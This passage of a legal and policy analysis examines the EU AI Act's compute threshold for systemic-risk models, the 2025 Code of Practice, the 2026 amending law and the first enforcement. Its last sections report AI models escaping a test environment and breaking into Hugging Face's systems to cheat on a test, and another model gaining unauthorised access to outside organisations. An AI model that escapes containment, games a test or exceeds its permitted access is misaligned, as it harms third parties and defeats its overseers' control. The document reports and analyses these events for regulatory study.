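Supporters of compute thresholds can reply that the leading companies also use the better algorithms, and combine them with more compute. The most capable models of any year will then usually be above the threshold, even if matching the previous year's models takes less compute than before.

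The strength of this reply depends on what the tier is for. The European Commission describes systemic risks as large-scale harm from the most advanced models "at any given point in time", or from others with an equivalent impact. If the purpose is to watch the leading models, missing one that only matches earlier leaders does little harm. But people worried about catastrophic risk care about what a model can do in absolute terms, so for them progress in algorithms is a reason to *lower* the threshold.

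Article 51 does not resolve this. It requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", and gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because a given ability then takes less compute, but better hardware is a reason to raise it, because more companies can then afford 10^25 FLOP.

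### Distillation and reasoning

Distillation makes the same problem worse, because a small model can gain abilities from a larger one that someone else trained. A developer could use Llama 3.1 405B to write a trillion tokens of private training text. This would take about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, since generating each token needs only the two operations per parameter for prediction. Training a model the size of Llama 3 70B on that text and 14 trillion other tokens would take another 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The total would be about 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the 10^25 threshold, because the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the larger model does not count.

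There are practical reasons for this exclusion. If the parent's compute counted, a tiny student model that learned from a large parent would enter the upper tier even if it could do little. A company that used another firm's model as the parent might not know how much compute went into it. The student is also usually weaker than its parent, which may already be in the tier. But a student that people can download and modify may be the more dangerous of the two, and only designation can bring it into the tier.

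Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, so part of their ability comes from compute used when people run them, which training compute does not include. Their scores are therefore a weaker guide to their training, so Epoch AI could not apply its usual method to OpenAI's o1 and o3.

The objection is weaker for the largest reasoning models than it first appears. Epoch AI thought o1 and o3 were probably built on models at least as capable as GPT-4o, which it already estimated had taken more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Training a model to reason also counts toward the threshold if the company that trained the base model does it. On a natural reading of the guidelines, this includes the compute used to generate the model's many practice answers during that training.

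The threshold's exclusion of small reasoning models is harder to defend. Epoch AI judged that o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were probably below the threshold because of their size. Such models can answer harder questions than their training compute would suggest. The Commission could designate one as posing systemic risk on the basis of its benchmark results, but Annex XIII does not mention the compute a model uses when it runs. The Commission can amend the annex by delegated act, so it could add this criterion without Parliament and Council renegotiating the law.

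### Reach and harm

Training compute has no direct connection to how many people a model affects. The presumption would not apply to a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, even if half of Europe's employers used it to sort job applications.

Annex XIII takes account of reach, and recital 111 would let the Commission consider the number of users when it sets thresholds. But the definition of systemic risk requires a risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and a company could argue that bias in a popular but less capable model is not. The rules for high-risk systems protect the applicants in this example more than the systemic-risk rules do.

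The 10^25 FLOP threshold is also only loosely linked to catastrophic harm. The EU has no equivalent of the lower threshold for biological models in President Biden's 2023 order. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, but the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, and a model that only designs proteins is probably not one. Epoch AI looked for biology models above 10^25 FLOP and found none, so the general threshold would not have covered specialised biology models either.

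The threshold only selects models for closer examination, so some false alarms are tolerable, especially when companies can contest them. Missing a risky model is more serious, because its developer does not have to evaluate it and the Commission may never learn what it can do.

### How many models exceed the threshold

Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, including GPT-4 at about 2.1 × 10^25. The list has no entries later than mid-2025, so the number in December 2026 must be higher. Epoch AI also named 22 models that it believed were below the threshold, though it could not rule out that they were above it.

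Epoch AI described nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, fourteen as low-precision and ten as speculative. In its wider database, it considers "speculative" figures accurate only to within a factor of 30. The Commission should eventually have better data, since companies have to report their own estimates. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of the models in the tier.

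In its May 2025 report, Epoch AI also projected how many models would be trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. Its researchers extrapolated trends in hardware, spending on the largest training run, the number of notable models each year and how many of those come close to the largest. The first model they knew of above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. They expected about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

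The projection is rough. The cautious scenario gave about 10 models for 2027 and the aggressive one about 80, and the range for 2030 was 61 to 528. But the count rose quickly in every scenario, and there will always be more models above 10^25 than above 10^26. The researchers concluded that regulators would have to supervise many models or raise their thresholds over time.

### The dispute over raising it

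France and Germany wanted a higher threshold, hoping to ease the burden on local companies, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Both governments had opposed the tiers in November 2023, and a higher threshold would place fewer models in the systemic-risk tier.

The French company Mistral had the most obvious interest in the change. It was the only EU developer on Epoch AI's list, with Mistral Large at an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and Mistral Large 2 at 2.1 × 10^25. A threshold of 10^26 would have excluded both from the presumption, along with most of their American and Chinese rivals. Epoch AI gave a compute figure for 25 of the 33 models, and only Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 were above 10^26.

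According to Bertuzzi, some experts, including Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2023 pause letter, also supported revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism. They may not have wanted the threshold raised. The Act already lets companies contest the presumption, so these experts presumably had an easier or clearer procedure in mind.

The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, although the Parliament or the Council can object. In July 2025 the Commission planned to brief the member states that September, and it preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law. Combining the two would have reopened a point the Commission could settle by itself, at a time when lobbyists were asking for much larger changes to the Act.

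By the following spring it had still made no commitment. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months, and that experts and governments had urged an update.

Raising the threshold once would help only briefly. In Epoch AI's central scenario, the compute used in the largest training run grows 4.6-fold each year, or tenfold in about eighteen months. A threshold of 10^26 would then be as far behind the leading models as 10^25 is now, and the governments would again be arguing over whether to raise it.

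The Commission could instead tie the threshold to the leading models. Epoch AI's database does something similar, classing a model as a "frontier model" if it was among the top five by training compute when it came out. Such a rule would keep the tier small and fit the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities. But the main advantage of counting compute is that a company can tell before training whether its model will qualify. Under this rule it could not be sure, because the answer would depend on what its competitors released in the meantime. A scheduled yearly increase in the threshold would be more predictable, though it would still remove some models from the tier that are as dangerous as they were the year before.

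The Commission had apparently adopted neither by early December 2026. Article 51 still contained the 10^25 figure in the consolidated law of 27 July 2026, after that year's amendments to the Act, and there was no public sign of a delegated act changing it. A developer whose new model passes the threshold but falls far short of the leading ones therefore still has to notify the Commission, argue that its case is exceptional, and meet the upper tier's duties while it waits for an answer.

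## Applying the systemic-risk rules: the Code of Practice and first enforcement

Article 55 requires companies with upper-tier models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It does not specify which tests they should run or how much risk is too much. Those details are in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the Commission published on 10 July 2025. According to Uuk, nearly a thousand stakeholders took part in drafting it.

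The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, and the safety and security chapter is for providers of models in the systemic-risk tier.

### The authors of the safety chapter

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the work. The cover of the safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) lists nine chairs and vice-chairs from three working groups. One group worked on assessing risks, one on technical ways to reduce them and one on how companies should manage them, according to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

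Two of the nine had been prominent in the debate of 2023. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the technical group, had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement. Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair of the governance group, was the first author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, the paper that suggested a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Because some of the same experts drafted the Code, the evidence of expert influence is much more direct than it is for the Act, where it consists mostly of dates and similar wording.

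The chairs and vice-chairs who wrote the Code mentioned "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had to take account of comments from companies and civil society, and the Code could only explain how to meet duties already in the Act.

### Four risks that every signatory must assess

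Recital 110 gave companies a long list of possible dangers without ranking them. The Code picks out four "specified systemic risks", which a signatory has to assess for every upper-tier model:

- helping people carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, or causing accidents with such materials;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model";
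- enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by automating the search for weaknesses in software;
- harmful manipulation, in which someone uses a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

Anderljung and his co-authors had used biological weapons and escape from human control as examples of severe risks in 2023. The Code's description of loss of control also brings back the idea of "corrigibility", which the June 2023 text had left undefined and the negotiators had dropped. The Code does not use that word, but an engineer can now tell that the concern is shutting a model down rather than fixing bugs.

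Manipulation is harder to assign to one side of the 2023 debate. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had warned the EU in 2021 about targeted election advertising, and Timnit Gebru and her co-authors had warned about fluent synthetic text that misleads people.

### The longer list

Most of what Gebru and the AI Now Institute had emphasised is in a separate list of examples, which includes discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, the environment, democratic processes, illegal content and the concentration of power. The exploitation of workers, which Gebru and her co-authors had also raised, is on neither list.

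Signatories have to consider the longer list, but they do not have to treat every risk on it as systemic. For each one, a company asks whether it fits the Act's definition, which requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. A new model might, for example, rank women's CVs below men's. Much weaker models have done the same, so the company could conclude that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities and do nothing more about it under this chapter.

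If the company does treat discrimination as a systemic risk, it has more freedom than with the four specified risks. It must define measurable levels of capability for those four and decide what to do at each level, but for other risks it may use different criteria if such levels are unsuitable.

Several of the Act's negotiators, including the Parliament's co-rapporteur Brando Benifei, objected to this ranking while the Code was still a draft. In the 2025 letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, they argued that the Act covers risks to fundamental rights and democracy and that a code could not make addressing them voluntary. The Code's drafters had a legal reason for the distinction in the Act's definition of systemic risk. But recital 110 lists bias and disinformation alongside weapons without giving weapons priority.

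### The safety framework

A signatory first writes a safety and security framework, which sets out how it will manage systemic risks across its models. The main part is a set of risk tiers. The Code leaves companies to define these, so the following example is invented. For cyberattacks, a company might use three tiers:

1. The model can explain weaknesses that are already public.
2. It can find unknown weaknesses in common software with an expert's help.
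3. It can plan and carry out an attack on a well-defended network alone.

At least one tier must lie above what the model can currently do. If the model is in the second tier, the company describes the safeguards it would need before one of its models reaches the third, and estimates when that will happen. It also chooses points during development at which it will run quick tests, such as when training reaches a certain amount of compute.

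Before releasing a model, the company carries out a full assessment. It identifies the risks, tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. The decision has to include a safety margin because tests can miss abilities and users can get around safeguards. If the risk is too high, the company adds safeguards and assesses the model again.

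Signatories of the Code promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This is the closest the EU rules come to the pause letter, which called for all laboratories to stop together. A signatory stops only when its model fails the company's own criteria, and it can resume once it has fixed the problem. A company that wants to keep going therefore has a reason to set its risk tiers high. The company makes the first judgement, but the AI Office receives the unredacted framework and can challenge the reasoning.

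### The model report

The company then writes a report on the individual model and normally gives it to the AI Office by the time of release. It has to include:

- how the company built the model and how it intends the model to behave, including the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation;
- the results of the safety tests, with at least five randomly chosen examples from each;
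- why the company considers the risks acceptable, and what would make that reasoning fail;
- reports from outside evaluators, or an explanation of why there were none;
- how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

The explanation of why a model is safe is useful because later evidence can show that it is wrong. A company might write, for instance, that its model is safe because it cannot find unknown weaknesses in software. If a researcher later shows that the model can, the company has to update its report. It generally has to update the reports on its most capable models every six months anyway. The public sees only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

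The Code also restores part of what supporters of outside audits lost in the trilogue. The final Act does not require providers to use independent experts, but the Code normally requires signatories to have their models evaluated externally. After release, signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules and publish their findings.

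AI Now had warned in 2023 that companies would treat narrow tests as a formality. The Code addresses this by requiring evidence that results hold outside the test environment, and some open-ended testing in which evaluators look for unexpected behaviour. Evaluators can only use methods that already exist, so the rigour of the testing depends largely on what "state of the art" means in a given year.

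The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. The company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or the environment or for violations of fundamental-rights law. Cybersecurity breaches include a model copying its own parameters out of secure storage.

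### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Mistral and Aleph Alpha also signed, although both had worried in 2023 that binding rules would hold them back. Many of the smaller firms on the list probably have no model in the systemic-risk tier and so have little to do under the safety chapter. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, is not on the list.

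Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, which covers catastrophic risk. It said that it "supports AI safety" (The Standard, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*) but considered the rules on transparency and copyright harmful (Outlook Business).

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, the company's head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

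A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with Articles 53 and 55. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it must demonstrate compliance in some other way, while signatories benefit from "increased trust". Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

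### Too much, or too little?

Kaplan's objection has some merit, because the Act does not require outside evaluators, a two-day deadline or a promise to stop development. The Commission answers that the Code is one way to comply and that a company with a better method may use that instead. This answer is convincing only if officials accept other methods. If they measure Meta against the Code, the Code will have become binding without Parliament or Council voting on its contents.

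The American administration went further and accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, as Bertuzzi also reported. Meta's refusal shows that companies had a choice, though the promise of gentler treatment put pressure on them. Virkkunen defended the Code as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. This was meant to reassure companies, but it would seem to confirm the view of anyone who thinks they had too much say.

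Civil society groups have been more concerned about whether anyone checks what the companies write. In November 2026, the AI policy organisations The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain published an open letter with two MEPs and researchers including Stuart Russell. They pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and wanted the EU to be able to verify figures such as training compute and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

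The Commission has the legal power to run its own evaluations, but it is less clear whether it has enough staff. In their July 2025 statement, the chairs called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for implementing the Act as a whole. They also found that nobody in the office had the job of following developments at the leading laboratories, because urgent deadlines took up everyone's time. The chairs had worked beside these officials for nine months, so their assessment deserves more weight than the usual request for a bigger budget.

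The chairs had written the chapter for about five to fifteen companies and wanted the Commission to keep the tier that small. Their position is part of the dispute over the compute threshold.

### What the 2026 amending law changed

While companies were preparing for these duties, the EU amended the AI Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

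The main delays in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) concern high-risk uses. The rules for listed uses such as recruitment will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Legislators blamed late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

The adopted text does not amend Articles 51 to 55, which contain the compute threshold and the duties of model providers. It also leaves alone the Commission's powers over models and the article on fines. Legislators did make some changes close to these rules:

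- The Commission can no longer adopt a legal act giving a code general validity. It now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. Legislators noted that codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a company complies, unlike the approved codes in the November 2023 draft.
- The AI Office must receive "adequate resources", but the law gives no number and leaves the budget procedure as it was.
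- The AI Office alone will supervise most products that a company builds on its own model, such as ChatGPT. For these it can inspect offices and impose daily penalties.
- The rule on written agreements between suppliers and the makers of high-risk products now expressly covers AI models, and authorities can fine companies that break it.

The last change gives the firm that builds a recruitment tool on GPT-4 a stronger claim to information from OpenAI, as ALLAI and others had wanted since 2022. But the firm cannot use the stronger claim until December 2027.

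The original plan covered only uses of AI, but because of the delay, the duties for models now apply while most of the rules for high-risk uses do not. A job applicant whom an AI system treats unfairly is in the worst position, because the Code leaves discrimination to the longer list and the rules for recruitment do not yet apply.

### Enforcement begins

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, order companies to reduce risks, and remove a model from the market. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing an information request. Models that were on the market before August 2025, including GPT-4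 and many others above the threshold, have until August 2027 to comply.

Uuk wrote in July 2026 that the AI Office had more than 125 staff. It also had a panel of 60 independent scientists to advise it. Only 36 people worked in the unit that evaluates models (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is a little over a third of the number the chairs had wanted for the safety unit.

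The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers in the upper tier received additional questions about Article 55. His firm represents model providers in the EU, and he had found the office "very cooperative" until then. The requests also covered copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The office also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which the chairs had recommended a year earlier.

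By then the Commission had a specific reason to ask about safety. In July, two OpenAI models had escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts and develops open AI models. Stan reported that they did it to cheat on the test. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations that summer.

Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, as saying on 11 September that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models. By 9 October the Commission had asked both companies for information about the incidents, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The companies had voluntarily supplied documents, but officials found them insufficient,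 according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

A further round of questions followed in November. According to Uuk's newsletter, which cites the news service Rapporteur, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. That question goes beyond the incidents, because a company that cannot follow what its model is doing will struggle to meet any of the Code's commitments on loss of control.

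### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, in a setup that had not yet been offered to customers. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to such a case.

The obvious argument against this is Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development "regarding AI systems or AI models" before they go on the market or into service. The Parliament's June 2023 text had a similar exclusion, but it mentioned only an "AI system" and applied only if the work respected fundamental rights and EU law. Read literally, it did not cover foundation models. This would have made little difference to most of Article 28b, because developers had to meet its duties by the time of release. Still, the final wording more clearly favours developers.

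But both texts also contain language that suggests the rules apply before a model's release. In June 2023 MEPs wanted providers to deal with foreseeable risks "prior and throughout development". Article 55 of the final Act covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", and Article 52 can require a company to notify the Commission before training begins. These provisions would achieve little if the Act applied to a model only from its release.

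One way to reconcile the two articles is to say that once a company releases a model or decides to, the duties also cover the model's earlier development. The company would then have to show that it had controlled the risks during training and testing. This reading gives effect to both articles, but a model that a company never decided to release would stay outside the law, which is the gap that worried the pause advocates.

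The exclusion, like the one in the June text, does not cover testing "in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that the test became a real-world one when the models reached Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI could answer that the Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and that this test was supposed to stay inside one. OpenAI's argument fits the wording better, but it is awkward to make because the company failed to contain the test.

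Whether the models were already on sale in the EU may matter more than either reading. Stan describes one of the two as OpenAI's flagship. If OpenAI was already selling that model in the EU, it could hardly claim that the model was still awaiting release, although it might claim that the test used a different version. According to Cornelißen, the Commission has declined to say which versions are available in the EU.

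OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the Code, which covers development "before and after a model has been placed on the market". A voluntary code cannot extend the Act, so breaking this commitment is not automatically an offence. But a company's safety framework applies both to its released models and to those it is still testing. If the framework failed to contain one model during a test, the Commission can ask whether it is good enough for the company's other models, without first proving that the Act covers the test. The October requests fit this approach, since Virkkunen said they concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

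OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU under the AI Act, according to Euractiv. This suggests that OpenAI thought the Act might apply, or that reporting was safer than staying silent, but the report does not settle whether the Act applied.

The Commission was still assessing both companies' replies on 6 December 2026. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month. If the Commission fines either company over the incidents, it will have to explain how it interprets the exclusion for testing, and the company can ask the Court of Justice to overrule the Commission.
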